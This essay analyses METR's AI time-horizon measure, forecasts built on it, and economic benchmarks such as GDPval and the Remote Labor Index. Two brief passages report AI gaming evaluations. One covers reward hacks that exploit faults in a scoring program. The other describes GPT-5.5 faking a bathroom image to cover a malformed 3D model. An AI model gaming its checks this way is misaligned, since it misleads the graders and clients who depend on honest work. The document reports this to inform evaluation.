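No existing test was both easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The first has 66 single-step tasks that each take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. The second, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, supplies most of the other tasks.

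METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI system with software tools attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
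4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls. If *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 1, the AI succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. METR finds that AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. For long tasks, METR has in mind work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work.

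### The series from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview

The first five values below come from the January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1, METR's current task set, and predate a correction METR made on 3 March 2026. The last two date from after the correction.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
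| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

The correction fixed a mistake in how METR fitted the curves. METR reported that this lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the figure for Opus 4.5 could fall to 4.3 hours.

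Changing the tasks made a larger difference. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%. METR attributes these changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between attempts.

The estimates also become less certain as models improve. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks the model can't do, and the best models now complete most of the set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. METR therefore calls any value above 16 hours unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and points to the interval for Opus 4.6.

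METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

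### Why AI fails more often at longer tasks

A longer task may simply have more steps at which to fail. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a model in which an AI runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time. If it has a 50% chance of getting through *h* hours of work, it has a 25% chance of getting through twice as much:

chance of success = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

Alternatively, a longer task may be more likely to contain one step that is too hard for the AI. In a simple version of this idea, the difficulty of each step is random and the AI succeeds if it can manage the hardest one. That gives

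chance of success = 1/(1 + *t*/*h*)

which is METR's curve with *k* = 1. The two formulas nearly agree for short tasks, but not for long ones. The table assumes a 50% time horizon of 12 hours.

| Human time | Same risk every minute | One step too hard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 99% |
| 3 hours | 84% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 167 hours | 0.006% | 7% |

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that hard steps matter. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt at these tasks had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts at the same task would all succeed only once in 64 cases. GPT-5 evidently could do some of the tasks but lacked something it needed for others.

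Kokotajlo expects each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete to take less time than the one before. He reasons that if an AI can reliably do projects that take people ten years, it is hard to see what skill it would still lack for a 160-year project. On an exponential trend, though, the four doublings from ten years to 160 would take as long as any earlier four.

The objection is that METR's measure doesn't have to become infinite. METR times only the people who succeed, so a problem that nearly everyone fails still counts as a ten-year task if the few who solve it take ten years. An AI could be better than people at every such problem and still fail at more than half of them. METR also found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a particular date.

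### One record and several doubling times

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. The January 2026 figures show how much the estimated doubling time depends on the starting year.

| Models since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
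|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The older task set gave slower growth for the recent periods, with doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The estimate for the period since 2024 depends on few models, and the horizons of the newest ones are the least certain.

Later estimates are mostly close to the 131-day figure. Poleg, who tracks METR's results file, lists doubling times of 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, based on 26 models. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The UK AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at 80% reliability.

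Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than those that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but all these figures are based on the assumption that every tenfold increase in length is equally hard. GPT-4 was at the bottom of the easier range in March 2023, and by Lee's figures OpenAI's o1 had passed the top of it by December 2024, with a time horizon of 40 minutes. Some of the apparent acceleration therefore came from the choice of scale.

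The easy stretch can't explain all of it, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already above 30 minutes, and the horizon rose from 1 hour to 5.3 hours in the nine months between its release and Opus 4.5's, doubling about every 113 days.

### From 12 hours to a working year

The wait for a longer horizon is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the doubling time. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings, and going to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4. In the table, the wait starts in February 2026.

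| Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 0.9 years (January 2027) | 1.8 years (November 2027) |
| Four months | 1.3 years (May 2027) | 2.5 years (July 2028) |
| 196 days | 2.0 years (February 2028) | 4.0 years (January 2030) |

Uncertainty about the starting point matters nearly as much as the doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, task length would reach a working month in about 5 months if it really started at 66 hours, but would take 20 months if it started at 5 hours.

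If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year after about 22 months instead of 30. It becomes infinite after 40 months, in June 2029. That date depends heavily on the rate of acceleration, and with a 5% reduction per doubling it comes after 80 months.

So far, people who extrapolated the older trend have tended to underestimate progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee writes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, the employee had forecast 24 hours, but within weeks the result for Opus 4.6 made even that look too low.

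### From task length to task coverage

Forecasters can't directly infer from a long time horizon what share of human tasks AI can do. Suppose 60% of the tasks in a job take 30 minutes, 25% take four hours and 15% take 40 hours. Suppose also that AI does as well on them as on METR's tests, with *k* = 1.

| 50% time horizon | Success, by number of tasks | Success, by hours | Tasks AI does with at least 80% reliability, by hours |
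|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 80% | 33% | 4% |
| 167 hours | 96% | 84% | 100% |

With a 12-hour horizon, coverage can be 80% or 4%, depending on the weighting and on how reliable the AI has to be. Coverage under the strictest measure then rises very quickly, because the 40-hour tasks account for most of the hours and all of them meet the 80% reliability standard at once.

Employers may need much more than 50% reliability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar and argues that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI. On METR's chart for 80% reliability, which Naam reproduces in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Mythos Preview has a horizon of about 4 hours, a quarter or less of its 50% horizon. In the table of chances above, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

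METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would distort the result.

The tests are also much tidier than most jobs. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR itself acknowledges. A computer program scores every task, AI systems don't have to work with or compete against others, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He also objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people.

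METR's contractors start with little knowledge of the project, like new hires, so their times are longer than those of someone who works on it every day. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. At that speed, a 12-hour task might take the person who normally does it a little over an hour.

Scores also depend on how METR counts cheating. An AI system sometimes gets full marks without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR searches for such "reward hacks" with language models and keywords, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore the attempt. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, completes four, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 70% if they count as successes. Counting cheating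 as failure puts the model's horizon below 16 hours, and either of the other methods puts it above.

### Whether other work follows the same trend

METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but the horizons themselves differ, and it expects those for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. It therefore doesn't claim that a horizon on software tasks applies to all work. If the trends are parallel, AI systems will reach the same horizons in other domains, but later. At a four-month doubling time, a domain whose horizon is 100 times shorter than software's would reach software's current level in 27 months.

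METR's researchers also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and found a doubling time of under three months. It is that short partly because the people who estimated how long the tasks take humans left out the time needed to learn the code. This makes short tasks look much shorter and widens the range of task lengths.

Critics give a reason to expect other domains to lag further behind. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of METR's tasks in the range that mattered at the time were cybersecurity and machine learning problems, which AI companies specifically train their models to solve. That range had only 14 tasks, so getting one or two more right raised the horizon noticeably. The companies have commercial reasons to train on such tasks, and the post doesn't accuse them of targeting METR's chart, but the resulting progress may not carry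 over to work they train for less.

The November results partly support this. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR employees judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither result shows whether AI is improving slowly at such work, because a model can be bad at something and still be improving quickly.

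OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents completed its researchers' tasks. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

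Drawing METR's kind of curve through these percentages, with each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint, gives rough horizons for real research work:

| Reliability | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of real work tasks that AI systems complete with 50% reliability is growing almost as fast as it is on METR's tests, but at 80% reliability it is hardly growing. The 80% figures are fragile because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI grouped, but Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the METR trend from June to October. He estimates that this horizon is now 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google is nine minutes.

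Naam estimates that the same companies' models would probably have scores on METR's scale 33 times as long as these figures for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. If experts who know the work are ten times as fast as METR's contractors, most of that gap comes from whose work is timed, and a factor of three or four remains, but the difference in growth is harder to dismiss.

One possible cause is that some real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length. Suppose that 15% of requests are too vague for any AI to complete. A model whose 50% horizon would otherwise be 12 hours then has one of about eight hours, while its 80% horizon falls much further, from three hours to 45 minutes. Better models would lengthen both horizons, but a slight rise in the share of vague requests could cancel the gain at 80%. This problem would not appear in METR's clean tasks.

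### Forecasts that take the trend into account

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, has relied on METR's measure more than most. It predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 because he now expected the horizon to double faster and had lowered the 80% horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one.

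If a year means 2,000 working hours, that lower requirement brings the date forward by only 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Mythos Preview had a 4-hour horizon at 80% in spring 2026, and reaching one year from there takes nine doublings. At four months each, that would happen in spring 2029, so Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median also depends on growth speeding up.

By August the group had become less confident in the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

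In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The new forecast is mainly a response to METR's visit to Anthropic. METR thought the twofold speed-up there could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it.

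That is a large change to base on one company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the underlying figure: Anthropic's scores on its own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

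Other forecasters expect the trend to slow. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". *METR Time Horizons*, a post that estimates the recent doubling time at 3.5 months, predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027 as spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) matures. If the doubling time stays at four months until the start of 2027 and then rises to eight, AI systems would reach a working-year horizon in early 2030 instead of mid-2028.

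The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters, gets much later dates. It counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

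| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI as defined above | 2047, if before 2100 |
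| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI as defined above | 2050, if before 2100 |

Forecasters' dates differ partly because they define the milestone differently. Metaculus users forecast two kinds of general AI, with dates four years apart, and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed expected machines to be able to do every occupation 56 years after they could do every task. AI could also replace AI researchers in 2027 without being better than the best lawyers and teachers. But Kokotajlo expects superintelligence to follow quickly, so he and the institute's median expert also disagree about what will happen.

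Forecasters can't be disagreeing only about METR's doubling time. Even with a doubling time of 196 days, the length of software tasks AI can complete would pass 100 billion working years before 2050. A lag in other domains doesn't explain the difference either, because at that rate an ability a thousand times behind software would reach software's current level in a little over five years. An expert who accepts the 2050 date has to expect the trend to slow sharply, or think that AI improves much more slowly at some of the required work than at METR's tasks. The institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

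OpenAI's records give that expert some support, though how much depends on the reliability required. Extending the rough trend for its research tasks at 50% reliability gives a working-year horizon in late 2030, while extending the trend at 80% gives one in 2046. Seven months of data can't establish either date, but the 80% horizon should be easier to check. If it keeps doubling every 19 months, it will still be under half an hour in late 2027, when Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace OpenAI's researchers.

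## Measured coverage of paid work since 2025

METR times people mostly on software tasks, so its trend doesn't show how much other paid work AI can do. Four newer measures cover a wider range. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared AI's work with that of other professionals. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents whole freelance projects. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, MIT researchers asked workers whether a manager would accept AI's answers without edits. Anthropic's "observed exposure" measure tracks the job tasks people already use its Claude models for. The newest scores range from 16% to 85%.

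| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | MIT study | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tasks | Professionals, in occupations OpenAI selected | Freelancers, from their past projects | Researchers, from the O*NET database | O*NET lists them, and Claude users determine which count |
| Number | 1,320, of which experts grade 220 | 240 | 6,648 | All tasks in about 800 occupations |
| What counts as success | An expert ranks AI's work equal to or above a professional's | AI's work matches the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it | A manager would accept the answer without edits | Enough people use Claude for the task at work |
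| First score | 13.7% (GPT-4o, May 2024) | 2.5% (October 2025) | 60% on 1.5-hour tasks (spring 2024) | 33% in computer and mathematical jobs (early 2026) |
| Newest score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | Just over 70% (summer 2025) | The same figure |

### What a tie with an expert is worth

To build GDPval, OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then used their own work as the basis for tasks that each take an expert about seven hours. A grader from the same occupation ranks the AI's work against a professional's, with neither labelled. Graders could sometimes guess which work was the AI's, because output from xAI's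 model, Grok, occasionally mentioned Grok by name.

GPT-4o scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range of jobs*, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released 15 months later, scored 38.8%, according to CoinGeek. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in that first round, at 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

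A score of 85% suggests that experts usually prefer AI's work, not that AI can do 85% of the tasks. Suppose AI's work were exactly as good as the professionals' on every task, and graders called a fifth of the comparisons ties and guessed on the rest. AI would score only 60% (40% wins and 20% ties). The comparisons also don't show whether the work is usable. AI's report can need correcting and still beat a weak human report, or be good enough to use and still lose to an excellent one.

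The Remote Labor Index also compares AI's work with a professional's, but its evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned work. When the index launched, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects by that standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

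GPT-5.5 scored 85% on one test and 6% on the other, within a few months. Most of the difference must come from the tests, because the model is the same.

### Why whole projects are harder

Mazeika and colleagues bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. They kept 240 projects, in fields including architecture, video, audio, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took over 100 hours and cost more than $10,000.

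One client wanted a 60-second animated advert for a tree-care company and supplied only a recorded voiceover. The AI had to invent, draw and animate the scenes and match them to the voice. Fable 5's animation was smoother than earlier models', but the Center for AI Safety judged that a client still wouldn't accept it as finished work.

A serious fault in any part can make a whole project fail. If a project has five parts and AI gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it completes only 17% of projects. This can't be the full explanation, because longer projects presumably have more parts, yet success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as the human working time rises. Models still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they can finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours.

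The MIT researchers also found only a weak link between length and difficulty. AI's success rate is about seven percentage points lower on tasks that take people ten times as long. The curve relating success rate to task length is a quarter as steep as the one METR found on its own tasks. This makes the 50% time horizon a poor summary of AI's ability outside software and similar work. It also distorts estimates of how fast AI is improving, because when the curve is nearly flat, a small rise in success rate produces a large increase in the time horizon. In the MIT data, the length of task that AI can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, while the success rate rose by only eight to ten percentage points a year.

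The kind of work probably matters more than its length. In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, nearly half of the early agents' failed projects were amateurish, and over a third were incomplete. The agents' successes were mostly in audio tasks, logos and other images, report writing and data retrieval. GDPval contains much more office work than the RLI, and its requests are precise. Performance falls when the requests leave out some of the context.

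Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may come from the extra resources agents have received since the first round. Their budget for each project has risen from $30 to $50, or to $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. They also now get up to 24 hours, professional design software and a second AI that criticises drafts. Fable 5 still completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, which had most of the same advantages.

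How the work is graded can matter more than the equipment. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until its grades for earlier models matched those of human graders. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human graders. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although the 3D model it delivered was malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file.

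Artificial Analysis (2026) has run GPT-6 Astra on the GDPval tasks. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the firm grades the work automatically instead of using human experts, so its results can't simply be added to OpenAI's series.

### One financial report in four measures

Suppose a small company needs a quarterly financial report. Somebody has to collect the accounts, ask the sales manager why revenue fell, build a spreadsheet, write a commentary and answer the owner's questions.

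In GDPval, the request would come with the accounts, the reason for the fall in revenue and exact instructions. AI would produce the spreadsheet and commentary, and a finance expert would compare them with a professional's. In the Remote Labor Index, the report would be a commission, so the spreadsheet, charts and text would all have to be good enough for the client. AI would have a better chance with the report than with an animation, since even the early agents had some success at report writing.

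The MIT study would probably include only the commentary. The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, then put all the necessary information into a written prompt and limited the answer to 700 words. A worker with relevant experience rated each answer from 1 to 9, and a score of 7 or more counted as usable without edits. Across all 41 models, 56% of answers in business and financial occupations passed. Pass rates ranged from 50% for legal work to 69% for the written parts of installation and repair work.

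Observed exposure is based on how people use Claude for a task, and nobody checks the resulting work. A task counts in full if people hand it over to Claude, half if they work on it together with Claude, and not at all if too few people use Claude for it. Anthropic lists financial analysts among the most exposed occupations. Anthropic (2026) found that documents and reports were the most common product of work conversations with Claude, at 20%.

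None of the four measures tests whether AI can find out from the sales manager why revenue fell. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index exclude work that requires talking to people, and the MIT prompts include the answer. AI could pass all three tests while an employee still had to ask the manager.

GDPval could include the tree-care advert, since some GDPval tasks involve video, but the MIT study could cover only the script. If people used Claude to write such scripts every day, observed exposure would rise even if AI produced none of the visuals.

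### What people and firms use AI for

Anthropic's "observed exposure" measure combines O*NET's task lists, Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of what language models could speed up, and records of how people use Claude. For computer and mathematical jobs, the ratings give 94%, but observed exposure is only 33%. Observed exposure is 75% for computer programmers, while 30% of US workers are in occupations with no measurable coverage, such as cooks and lifeguards. These figures date from March 2026 at the latest, when Anthropic corrected one of the charts, according to TechInformed.

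The 33% is hard to interpret because tasks people do with Claude's help count half as much as tasks they delegate to it. It could mean that people hand a third of the work to Claude entirely, or that they use Claude as an assistant for two thirds of it. If people worked with Claude on every task but never delegated one, the figure would be 50%. The figure also leaves out everything people do with other companies' models.

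Claude users think AI can do more than observed exposure suggests. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 of them in spring 2026, and the share of their tasks they said AI could do on its own was consistently higher than the observed figure for their occupation. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year. The respondents use Claude regularly, and about 30% of them work in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, so their answers are weak evidence about the workforce as a whole.

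The US Census Bureau surveys firms about their AI use. Its working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% for the months up to early May, and TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter.

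Adoption is higher when measured by workers instead of firms, because large firms use AI more. Firms that used AI at the turn of the year employed 32% of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. None of these figures is a share of tasks. For example, a firm with 500 employees counts as a user even if it uses AI only to draft letters.

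### Straight lines and S-curves

Three of the measures have scores for at least two dates. The table extends each pair of scores along a straight line and along an S-curve that levels off at 100%. On the S-curve, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grow by the same factor each month. The resulting dates come only from this arithmetic and assume that the graders' standards stayed the same.

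| Measure | Scores used | Straight line reaches 100% | S-curve reaches 95% | S-curve reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 38.8% (August 2025), 84.9% (April 2026) | July 2026 | September 2026 | Spring 2027 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025), 15.8% (June 2026) | 2030 | Early 2028 | Mid-2028 |
| MIT study, 1.5-hour tasks | 60% (spring 2024), 70% (summer 2025) | 2029 | 2031 | 2036 |

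Patwardhan and colleagues described OpenAI's progress on GDPval as roughly linear. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5 would have predicted 53% for April 2026, and an S-curve would have predicted 58%, both well below the 85% that GPT-5.5 scored.

On the S-curve, the Remote Labor Index also rises from 16% to reach 95% three years before the MIT tasks do, although AI already succeeded at 70% of the MIT tasks in 2025. One reason is that the MIT data end before the models of 2026 and miss the period in which the other two scores rose fastest. The MIT researchers project that AI will succeed at 88% to 97% of most of their tasks by 2030. They consider this a fast scenario because it assumes that progress continues at the pace of recent years.

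A score near zero is weak evidence of when AI will be able to do every task, because it depends on a handful of successes. The 2.5% score on the Remote Labor Index came from six successful projects out of 240, and luck alone could plausibly have produced anything from three to twelve. The S-curve would reach 95% in the summer of 2027 if there had been three successes, and in late 2028 if there had been twelve.

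We also can't tell from early scores where the curve will level off. Suppose AI can never do more than 40% of the projects, perhaps because the rest require taste that models lack. An S-curve with that ceiling fits the same two scores as one that levels off at 100%. Halfway between the two dates, the curves are close, at 6.9% and 6.5%, but by June 2027 they reach 38% and 79%. The next results should be more informative, because for February 2027 the straight line gives 29% and the S-curve that levels off at 100% gives 58%.

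On GDPval, the last few points before 100% may reflect differences of taste, because human graders agree with each other only 71% of the time. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 1.9 points, or about four of the 220 tasks, and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored lower than either. Even a perfect score would cover only the kinds of work OpenAI included in the test.

A change in the wording of the Census survey can shift a forecast by years. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and it now asks whether they use it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). About 9% of firms said yes to the old question in mid-2025, and 18% said yes to the new one at the end of the year. If the two results are treated as one series, adoption appears to double in six months, and an S-curve fitted to them reaches 95% of firms in 2028. An S-curve fitted only to answers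 to the new question reaches 95% in the mid-2030s. Even that date is uncertain, because it depends on a rise of about three points in less than half a year.

### Slow adoption or incomplete tests

The gap between ability and use may mean that AI can already do much more than employers ask of it. Anthropic gives the example of authorising drug refills, which Eloundou and colleagues rated as a task that a language model could speed up. Anthropic agrees with the rating but has never seen anybody use Claude for this task. Anthropic suggests that legal rules, specialised software and the need for human checks slow adoption.

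Firms that sell AI have found uses for it that most other firms haven't. OpenAI says that more than 85% of its staff use Codex, its coding agent, every week. One employee automated a weekly business report and saved five to ten hours a week, and the finance team used Codex to get through 24,771 tax forms two weeks faster than the year before. These examples come from the company that sells the product, but the tasks don't seem peculiar to OpenAI, and many other firms could presumably automate their weekly reports too.

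Businesses in general don't seem to be rushing to adopt AI. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using it within six months, and by then just over 21% were. Over roughly the same period, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold.

The other reading is that the tests leave out what makes jobs hard. Brand and Burnham argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are so well defined and self-contained that high scores wouldn't imply automation of whole digital professions. Experienced workers seem to agree. In Anthropic's survey, people with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgement and knowledge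 of the situation.

Unreliable output is one reason an employer may reasonably decide that AI isn't worth using for a task yet. In the MIT study, AI succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less. If three in ten answers to longer tasks are unusable and nobody knows in advance which ones, an employee has to check them all.

Slow adoption can't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index or the failures in OpenAI's internal records. The index's evaluators assume a client who is willing to accept AI's work, and they still rejected five out of six of Fable 5's projects. Nearly everyone at OpenAI uses AI tools, yet the company's agents fail most of its longer research tasks.

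For short written tasks, slow adoption is the more convincing explanation. In 2025, workers judged about 70% of AI's answers usable without changes, and the models have improved since. If firms are just slow to adopt AI, use should keep rising for years even without better models, as dial telephones kept spreading long after the switches worked. If the obstacle is the parts of the job that AI can't yet do, use will level off until it can do things like find out why revenue fell.
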